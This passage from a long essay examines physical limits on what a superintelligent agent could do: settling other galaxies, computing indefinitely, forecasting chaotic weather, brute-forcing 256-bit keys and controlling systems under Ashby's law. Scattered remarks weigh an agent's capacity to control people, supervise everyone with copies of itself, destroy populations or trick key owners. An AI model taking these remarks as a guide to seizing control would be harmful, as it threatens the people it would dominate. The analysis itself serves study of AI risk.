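| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

The ranges are shorter than Ord's because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands, and the counts include only bright galaxies.

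The launch time depends on the probes' mass and speed. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of the speed of light has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the Dyson swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and that the launchers waste half of that power, so the launch would take six hours.

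"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and estimates that this would take 31 years. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collector delivers about 3 gigawatts. If a tenth of that power is used to lift rock off the planet for five years, and half the rock is usable, the result is nearly 700 square kilometres of new collector. Six such rounds would produce enough collectors to enclose the Sun.

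The energy adds up in the calculation that Mercury could be dismantled in 31 years, but the five years per round is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the growth of the mining machinery. Most of the planet would be launched in the last four years, with a mass equal to roughly a thousand years of world steel production leaving every second. If the launchers wasted as much energy as they put into lifting the rock, and Mercury had to radiate it all away, its surface would reach about 7,000 kelvin, hotter than the Sun's. So 31 years looks far too short, unless the launchers waste almost no energy or the rock carries the heat away with it.

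The date makes very little difference, however. A swarm a thousandth of the size could power the launches in 250 days, and by Ord's figures an agent that spent a million years on the project would lose almost none of its reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. If the fission rocket got a quarter of the assumed energy from its fuel, its exhaust speed would halve and the mass ratio would be squared. The probe would then weigh 31 million tonnes instead of 35. As for dust, at 99 per cent of the speed of light a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

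R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies they get 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, R would be about 7 × 10¹⁴.

The value of A is just as doubtful. They assume a cross-section of one square centimetre while the probe coasts, apparently for the heavy probes too. A 15-tonne probe that narrow, with the density of water, would be 150 kilometres long. With a cross-section of 100 square centimetres, their formula gives over ten trillion fusion probes per galaxy, so a compact probe would need shielding, which they mention but don't design. They don't design the launcher either. A magnetic gun that accelerated a probe to 80 per cent of the speed of light at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be 60 million kilometres long, about Mercury's distance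 from the Sun.

Shorter hops would solve most of the dust problem, because R depends exponentially on distance and neighbouring galaxies are often only a few million light-years apart. Each colony would have to build new launchers, but a few thousand years of construction is short compared with the flight. The machines would still have to work after millions of years in space, whereas the longest-serving spacecraft, the two Voyagers, were launched in 1977.

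The study makes a strong case that energy would not prevent an agent from reaching other galaxies. Its case that a machine could survive the journey and stop at the end is much weaker, so intergalactic settlement seems physically possible but not yet clearly feasible. The absence of visible aliens is also slight evidence against its feasibility. In discussing this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. Perhaps nobody was there to launch any, but the journey may also be harder than it looks.

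### Dyson's case for endless thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite store of energy could support an unlimited amount of thought, provided the expansion of the universe slows down. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* quotes his line that the pulse of life "will beat more slowly as the temperature falls but will never ...".

Dyson assumed that a creature at temperature T thinks at a rate proportional to T and uses power proportional to T². A colder creature therefore thinks more slowly but gets more thought from each joule. However, its ability to radiate heat falls as T³, faster than its power use, so below some temperature it has to hibernate to avoid overheating. If it is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, its average rate of thought is proportional to T² and its average power to T³. Now let T fall with time t as t^(−0.4). Then

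total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−0.8) dt

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−1.2) dt

The first integral, the creature's total thought, grows without limit as t^0.2, while the second, its total energy use, approaches a fixed value. Each doubling of total thought requires t to grow 32-fold. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

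Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, explain why this ruins the scheme. In a universe that accelerates because of constant dark energy, every observer has a horizon, beyond which nothing that happens can ever affect them. Quantum theory gives this horizon a temperature,

T = ħH/2πk

where H is the final expansion rate, and ħ and k are the same constants as in the limits on computing. That comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing can get colder without a refrigerator, which itself uses energy. Dyson's argument needs T to keep falling for ever. Once T stops, erasing a bit always costs at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. That is a tiny amount, but a finite supply of energy pays for only a finite number of erasures.

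Reversible computing doesn't make the scheme work. A real machine has to erase its errors, and even a perfect one has a finite memory. With N bits, it can go through at most 2^N different states before it starts repeating itself.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that Dyson's scheme fails in a universe whose expansion slows down, because a finite quantum system has a lowest energy level and can't go on shedding heat in ever smaller amounts. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) rejects this argument. Dyson replied, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), that the scheme still works for a mind that computes with continuous quantities instead of digits. Krauss and Starkman and their critics agree that life must end in a universe with constant dark energy, but the dispute over other kinds of universe remains open.

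### Two limits near 10¹²⁰

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much computation the horizon allows. They imagine an agent that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can usefully go only halfway to the horizon, so they cover an eighth of the volume within it, and the expansion of space weakens the returning radiation by another factor of eight on average. The agent collects at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the horizon temperature.

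This bound is about 2⁴⁰⁰, so computing power could not double every 18 months for more than 600 years. The bound assumes that processing each bit uses the minimum energy needed to erase one. It covers only results that reach one place, so colonies that never report back could do additional computation with their own matter. By the same method, all the matter in the reachable universe would provide enough energy for roughly 10¹²² erasures.

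In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd reaches a similar number for a different quantity, the most computing the universe can have done since the Big Bang if every interaction between particles counts as an operation. He multiplies the energy in the observable universe by the maximum number of operations per joule per second and by the age of the universe, which gives at most 10¹²⁰ operations. They act on at most 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

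Lloyd's figure therefore covers the past and includes matter that nobody controls, while Krauss and Starkman's covers the future of an agent that gathers energy and uses it to erase bits. The numbers are close because both formulas contain c⁵/ħG multiplied by the square of a cosmic timescale, where G is the gravitational constant. Lloyd uses the present age of the universe and Krauss and Starkman use 1/H, which are nearly equal today. Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ does not limit what an agent could compute from now on, though it is sometimes useful for comparison.

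### Waiting for the cold

If erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, an agent with a fixed store of energy might be able to compute more by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilisations may already be doing this, which would explain why we don't see them. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 kelvin today. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and a joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. At that rate, an agent could do more computation with the mass-energy of the Earth than it could with that of the whole observable universe today.

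Sandberg and colleagues concede that a real machine would gain much less. It would have to run very slowly, since a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from one erasure at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer helps reduce errors. Their more realistic machine runs at that temperature and gains a factor of about 300 million over computing today.

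Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting is unnecessary. (Aestivation is sleeping through the summer, as some animals do.) They argue that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by dumping it into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter far from its maximum entropy, and a computer can move its unwanted bits into that matter instead. Each bit of order in the matter can be used to erase one bit in the computer, in any era and at any background temperature.

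For example, a row of a million blank memory cells can absorb a million unwanted bits, whether today or in a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues mention that ordered atomic spins could be used to erase bits, but they expect that making such a store would take work unless one occurs naturally. Bennett and colleagues answer that such stores are plentiful in nature. This seems to remove the general case for waiting, though an agent that had used up its ordered matter and could shed entropy only into the sky would still do better to wait until the universe is colder.

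### If dark energy is changing

The limits on reach and on endless thought both depend on dark energy staying constant, and recent measurements cast some doubt on this. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other data, their map favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova measurements they included. Physicists usually require five before claiming a discovery. A later recalibration of the supernova data behind the 4.2 figure lowered it to 3.2.

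Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. What an agent could do depends on the value of w in the far future.

| w in the far future | Expansion | Reach | Endless thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Faster than exponential | Finite | Impossible: expansion tears everything apart at a finite date |
| Exactly −1 | Exponential | 16.5 billion light-years | Impossible: the temperature has a floor |
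| Between −1 and −1/3 | Accelerating, but more gently | Finite | Disputed: the floor can sink towards zero |
| Above −1/3 | Not accelerating | No final limit | Disputed: Dyson's original case |

For the third row, Freese and Kinney find that life could last indefinitely in some models where dark energy fades.

The 2025 analysis fits w with a simple formula. If that formula continued to hold, the acceleration would end in roughly five billion years and w would then rise above −1/3, removing the final limit on reach. But the formula only summarises past behaviour, and no tested theory predicts how w will change. An agent might also gain less than the table suggests. Ord notes that most matter may have decayed before anyone could reach the more distant galaxies, and that in a large enough universe an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others.

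We can be more confident that an agent couldn't reach everywhere than that it couldn't last forever. Whatever dark energy does, an agent can't reach a galaxy before light could, so its territory will be finite at any given date. Most visible galaxies will probably stay out of reach forever, but this is less certain because it requires the expansion of the universe to keep accelerating. Endless thought is impossible if dark energy is constant, but it is an open question if dark energy fades. None of these limits rules out a very long future, since the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

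## What cannot be predicted, inferred or computed

An agent with a galaxy's worth of computers and trillions of years to run them still could not answer some questions. In some systems, tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. Some past events left too few traces for anyone to work out what happened. Some problems have so many possible answers that no computer could try them all.

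### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Heninger and Johnson argue that even if exact knowledge of the present is enough to predict the future exactly, approximate knowledge may not be enough to predict it even approximately. They are replying to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the state of everything in the universe at one instant. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain for such an intellect.

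In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in the starting state grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore look ahead for a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon is the time before small measurement errors grow large enough to ruin a forecast. When errors grow exponentially, the horizon increases with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy, so every tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same amount of time. If errors double every day, instruments a thousand times as accurate add about ten days, and instruments a million times as accurate add about twenty.

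*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers an idealised flat, frictionless table on which a ball bounces between round disks. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk's curved surface at slightly different angles, so they bounce off in different directions and move further apart. An error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it is 5¹², or about 240 million, times larger. An error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has then become 2.4 centimetres, about as large as the disks themselves, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

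A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Placing it with atomic precision, which is ten million times finer, would let the player predict only ten more.

Heninger argues that the uncertainty principle rules out doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If an 80-gram ball takes a tenth of a second between bounces, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of about √(ħt/2m), or 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. The atoms in the ball and the disks constantly jiggle, so a real player would probably fail well before that. But correcting the limit makes little difference, since another ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten bounces.

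AI Impacts points out that a forecaster can often still predict the statistics of chaotic motion. On the pinball table, a good simulation could estimate how often the ball escapes within five bounces.

### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

By this formula, better instruments can always extend a forecast, however slowly. The atmosphere may be less forgiving, because small disturbances in it grow faster than large ones. In the simplest theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in 0.63 times as long. Suppose errors take five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half that size. The whole climb, starting from infinitely small errors, then takes

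5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 13.5 days

The five days are only an example. Measuring smaller eddies adds shorter and shorter times, and the sum is finite whatever the first number is. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this kind of argument in 1969, and researchers now often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for the limit on weather prediction using ICON, a physics-based model. They ran sets of forecasts with starting errors between 100 and 0.1 per cent of today's. Down to about 10 per cent, smaller errors lengthened the forecast horizon logarithmically, as expected. Below that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error the user will accept, and it comes from forecasts that all started from the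 same day in June 2021.

The most direct challenge to a two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Repeating this many times lowered the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average. In 61 forecasts whose starting states they adjusted to reduce error over 32 days, some skill lasted for 33 days and useful skill for 27.5.

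Vonich and Hakim's adjustments to the atmosphere's starting state were about as large as the usual errors in estimating that state. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should produce a good month-long forecast. They repeatedly found states that did, so they suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

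Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the next month's weather to adjust the starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and offer the result only as proof that good starting states exist. It may not prove even that, because someone who already knows the weather can use GraphCast's sensitivity to small changes to push the model along the right path. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change to the starting state can grow up to a billionfold (2³⁰) in 30 days. In the method's favour, the month of weather contains about 60 times as many numbers as the starting state, so the adjustments can't simply store the answer.

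Vonich and Hakim tested the adjusted states in Pangu-Weather, a model of a different design. The adjustments reduced its error at four days by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap. But if the adjustments had mainly corrected mistakes about the atmosphere, its error should have fallen further.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), casts further doubt on the original result. This time they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 forecasts. A correction with 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one per cent of the model's size, cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. A close fit to known weather therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state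 or the model. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and GraphCast's gain from those changes fell from 79 per cent to 31 per cent. They now write that the risk of overfitting makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

The choice of model may also have made the result look stronger than it is. Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 kilometres at the equator, which is far too coarse to show a thunderstorm. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that coarse training data explain both why AI weather models are so accurate and why they lack the butterfly effect. They trained networks of identical design on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained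 only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse, and tiny errors in it grew explosively, much as they do in the system itself.

Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days when it advances 24 hours at a time, but for only 2 days when it advances one hour at a time, and small errors grow much faster in the one-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a coarse model learns the average effect of small, fast processes without inheriting their errors.

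In other tests, Selz and Craig found that none of six AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. The apparent prediction limit in several of them came only from amplified numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) reports that four recent models are also poor at capturing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

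None of this proves the two-week limit, which itself rests on physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim did compare their forecasts with real weather, but a model that leaves out small-scale errors cannot reliably show how much those errors matter. The best current guess is that an agent with superb instruments could extend useful forecasts from about ten days to about two weeks, and perhaps somewhat further. For a particular day next year, its forecast could be little more accurate than the seasonal average.

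### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable as well. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If chaos amplifies errors all the way from atoms to the whole brain, no agent could measure a brain precisely enough to predict exactly what somebody will do much later. Researchers have not settled whether it does. AI Impacts calls the evidence "less clear than we had hoped", though chaos seems possible on nearly every scale relevant to behaviour. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists who suggest that brains may even use chaos to estimate probabilities.

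Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person whose responses it can't predict. They also conclude that copying a brain in software may be much harder than it looks, because a simple model with a few variables can't replace a chaotic neuron. If the proteins inside the neuron also amplify errors, the copy might have to include individual atoms.

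A copy would need all that detail to do exactly what the original would have done next week, but it might not need it to think and act like the original, just as a climate model can produce a realistic January without reproducing any particular one. In a reply to Heninger and Johnson, one commenter points out that human brains reliably achieve unlikely things, such as getting people to the Moon. The commenter argues that chaos has no predictable useful effects beyond those of a random number generator, so a program could use a random number generator instead.

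Heninger and Johnson accept that typical behaviour is fairly easy to imitate in simple chaotic systems, but not in systems whose statistics also change chaotically. Nobody knows whether brains are systems of the second kind. People's characters stay recognisable for decades, which suggests that the statistics of their brains' behaviour don't change very much.

Another reader of Heninger and Johnson doubted that unpredictability would hold an agent back much, because a sensible planner looks for plans that work without forecasts of unpredictable things. For example, people can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring, so they build roofs. A reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly argued that control usually means avoiding situations that would take a genius to handle.

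This is a good reply for any goal that can be reached in many ways, but not when the goal is the prediction itself, such as winning a bet on next year's weather. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting a system needs only short forecasts, so the prediction horizon limits it much less than it limits an agent that has to act once and wait.

### Learning from very little data

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He argues more broadly that people extract only a small part of the information in what they see.

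An ideal learner compares two laws, A and B, with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true) / (probability of the data if B is true)

If two physical laws predict the same pixels in a video, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the video doesn't change the odds of one law against the other, however intelligent the agent analyzing it is.

Suppose three video frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, show an apple falling from rest. It falls 0.5 centimetres between the first and second frames and 1.6 centimetres between the second and third, which gives a single estimate of its acceleration. Near the Earth, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres over this fall. That is less than the width of an atom, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames also can't show that gravity weakens with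 height, because over two centimetres it weakens by less than one part in a hundred million. The rule "things speed up downwards at a constant rate" fits the frames just as well as either theory and is simpler. Unless the agent knows how large apples are and how fast the camera runs, it can't tell the Earth's gravity from the Moon's.

The frames may show more than an apple, including a bent blade of grass, which Yudkowsky mentions, the colour of the sky and noise from the camera's sensor. These details would rule out many possible worlds, but it is hard to see how they would favour Einstein's theory over Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that the agent would consider relativity, and a learner that works through every short theory in turn would reach relativity without seeing an apple.

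People have also overestimated how much data a task requires. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting weather purely from past records would require about 10³⁰ years of data, whereas AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, but a neural network learns general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. So a shortage of data is a firm limit only when the data fit several answers equally well, because then no learning method can choose between them.

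### Reconstructing a dead person

Rebuilding a dead person's mind from letters, photographs and other people's memories is limited by how much information those records contain. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, so describing them takes at least 10¹⁴ bits if each connection needs one bit. Someone who left ten million words, far more than almost anyone writes, left about 10⁸ bits at ten bits per word. Each bit can at best halve the number of brains that fit the records, so out of 2^(10¹⁴) possible brains, at least 2^(10¹⁴ − 10⁸) would still fit. The writings would therefore determine at most one millionth of the bits needed to describe the brain.

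That comparison is too pessimistic, because human brains have much in common and many connections may not affect who somebody is. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's limit) estimated that an adult remembers only about 10⁹ bits. By that measure, ten million words could supply a tenth of a person's memories only if every word recorded something an agent couldn't have guessed. But most people who have ever lived left no writing.

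The missing information may still exist, since the laws of physics take different past states to different present states. But it has spread into the motions of countless molecules and into light that has left the Earth. Light that left in 1900 is now about 126 light-years away, and nothing can catch up with it.

Calculating the past from the present is even harder than forecasting. Friction and mixing smooth out differences as time runs forwards, so they magnify errors when a calculation runs backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that ordinary simulations fail catastrophically in reverse. One of their AI weather models could reconstruct the past 6.5 days, compared with forecasting 9.1 days ahead, but they attribute this partial success to the lack of fine detail in its training data.

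A superintelligence could probably make a person who fitted every surviving record of someone who had died. But a vast number of different people would fit those records equally well, and it would have no way to find out which one matched the original. The obstacle is missing data, so a well-preserved brain or decades of continuous recordings would leave far fewer candidates.

### Undecidable problems

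Some questions have definite answers that no general method can find. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

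No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing published a proof along these lines in 1936, and it applies to any agent that works by computation. People can still settle individual cases. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines, a very simple kind of computer, eventually stop when started with a blank memory. Those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps. Predicting whether some six-state machines stop would require solving open problems in number theory.

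The proof that the halting problem is undecidable assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real computers. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so an observer could in principle find out which by waiting. With 400 bits of memory, the wait could last 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, or about 10¹²⁰, which is roughly Krauss and Starkman's limit on how many bits an agent could ever process. In practice, the number of steps usually limits a physical agent long before undecidability does.

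### Problems with too many possible answers

A delivery driver who has to visit 25 towns and return home can choose from about 3 × 10²³ routes. Checking whether one route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes 25 additions, but finding such a route may take far longer. This problem belongs to a class called NP, the yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The class P contains the problems that a program can solve quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n.

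Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, which would mean that the hardest problems in NP have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it. A stronger guess, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that for some of these problems the number of steps must grow exponentially with the size of the input. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of that hypothesis among the things AI systems have already produced. Even a correct refutation wouldn't show that P equals NP, since the number of steps could still grow faster than any fixed power of the input size.

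The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results from computational complexity theory would do little to hold back a superintelligence. They generally concern exact solutions to the worst cases as problems grow without limit. An agent can instead accept a good answer to the case in front of it, buy more computers, or find an easier problem whose solution serves the same purpose. Its rivals face the same computational limits, so even a small advantage over them may be enough to win.

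When an exact solution would take too much computation, an agent can sometimes use an approximate one instead. Researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length, although examining every route would be infeasible. But this approach helps only when a nearly correct answer is nearly as good as the best one. It doesn't help to decrypt a message, because a good cipher produces gibberish if even one bit of the key is wrong.

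### Searching for a 256-bit key

Modern ciphers often use keys of 256 bits, which gives 2²⁵⁶, or 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possibilities. Suppose an agent tries them all and erases just one bit for each, which is absurdly generous, since testing a key takes thousands of operations. At Landauer's limit and room temperature, the search needs

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in its ten-billion-year life, so the full search would take the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. On average the agent would find the key halfway through, after using the output of nearly 1.5 trillion. Other search methods would change these figures a great deal.

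| Method | Least energy (joules) | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer at room temperature | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ | Lifetime output of 2.8 trillion Suns |
| Ordinary computer at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today | 3 × 10⁵⁴ | Lifetime output of 25 billion Suns |
| Ordinary computer at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, in the far future | 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ | Lifetime output of about 90 Suns |
| Reversible computer at room temperature, with one error in 10¹⁵ steps | 3.3 × 10⁴¹ | The Sun's output for 28 million years |
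| One quantum computer at room temperature | 10¹⁸ | Humanity's energy use for 14 hours |

The entry for the reversible computer covers only the erasure of its errors, not the time the search would take. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 60,000 years, even if testing each key took only one operation.

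A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can find one item among N in about √N steps, so searching 2²⁵⁶ possibilities takes roughly 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, steps. Even if each step erased one bit, a superintelligent agent could supply the energy. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (Aaronson, 2004) shows that quantum search keeps this advantage even though signals can't cross the machine faster than light.

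The steps have to run one after another, and at a billion per second they would take about 10²² years. Dividing the work among quantum computers helps less than dividing it among ordinary ones, because a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. Finishing within a year would take about 10⁴⁴ quantum computers, which together would use at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a million years.

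These figures apply only to an agent that tests keys without exploiting a weakness in the cipher. Some older encryption systems have such a weakness. The widely used RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, which a large enough quantum computer could do quickly with Shor's algorithm. Aaronson shows that quantum computers would have no comparably fast method for the hardest problems in NP if they could only test answers through a black box that hides the problem's structure. But a real cipher is not a black box, and nobody has proved that the ones in use have no shortcut. An agent could also look for a copy of the key or trick the owner into revealing it.

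## What it takes to control matter, people and rivals

An agent that can't forecast next month's weather can still keep a greenhouse at 20 °C, because a thermostat only has to respond to the current temperature. To control something is to keep it within a chosen set of states despite disturbances. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) defines survival the same way. A mouse that escapes from a cat has survived, even if it has lost an ear, because it is still in one of the states we call "alive".

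Destruction is much easier than control, because few of the possible arrangements of a thing's parts are the ones the controller wants. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Only one is fully sorted, and any careless shuffle will destroy it. The operators of a power grid must match supply to demand every second, while a saboteur has to succeed only once. Wiping out a population would therefore be far easier for an agent than keeping it in a particular condition for centuries.

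### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby describes control as a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It can also force *b* or *c*, so it has complete control. If it can't use column γ, it can't get *a* when the disturbance is 3.

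Suppose a table has a row for each of r disturbances and a column for each of a regulator's c possible responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can then get any given outcome in at most c rows, one for each column, so it can't limit the number of different outcomes to fewer than r/c. For example, a regulator with 32 responses facing 1,024 kinds of disturbance can't limit the outcomes to fewer than 32. This is the law of requisite variety. As Ashby points out, the law doesn't depend on the properties of matter, so no new device could overturn it.

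One of his exercises applies the idea to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each with manoeuvres that take a million bits a day to describe. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, so however brilliant the general is, he has less than 6 per cent of the 10 million bits that complete control would require.

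The law is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that every disturbance needs its own response. A tortoise's shell stops many kinds of bite, and an agent can often build a wall instead of working out a reply to each attack. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

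Ashby also claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that the future would have to test this. A dictator gets round the limit by using officials, who make choices for him but may have aims of their own. A superintelligence could run copies of itself instead. Even at Cannell's estimate of a kilowatt per agent, the power humanity uses today could run a full-time AI supervisor for everyone.

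### What a controller must learn

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that a controller's knowledge limits how much order it can create. (This is the same Lloyd who designed the one-kilogram computer.) They measure a system's disorder by its entropy in bits and show that

ΔH(with measurement) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

Here ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, "blind" means the largest reduction any action could achieve without looking at the system, and I is the number of bits the controller learns by looking. Each bit the controller learns therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds that the blind maximum must be taken over every possible starting condition, not just the actual one.

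Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't improve the odds of heads, because either action leaves them even. One look supplies one bit, which is exactly enough to guarantee heads. Shuffling a pack of cards takes no information about their order, but sorting a well-shuffled pack by moving cards around takes log₂(8 × 10⁶⁷), or about 226 bits.

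In the proof, the controller, the system and its surroundings form a closed whole with constant total entropy. If the controller has no information about the system, the system can lose only as much entropy as the controller and surroundings can absorb. Information the controller already has about the system raises that limit only by its own amount.

Some actions create order without measurement. A magnet under a table could pull a weighted coin heads up, but losing that bit of information releases heat into the surroundings, as Landauer's limit requires. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar results for controllers that measure repeatedly, and for living cells, where the number of chemical signals limits how steady a cell can keep its supply of a molecule.

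These limits matter most for an agent that wants control over fine detail. A thermostat can keep a litre of room air at a steady temperature, but steering every molecule in it is much harder. The molecules collide about 9 × 10³¹ times a second, and each collision creates at least one bit of new uncertainty about where they will go. Unless the agent simply froze the air, it would have to learn at least that many bits a second. Erasing those bits to free its memory would take about 250 gigawatts.

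### Steering a chaotic system

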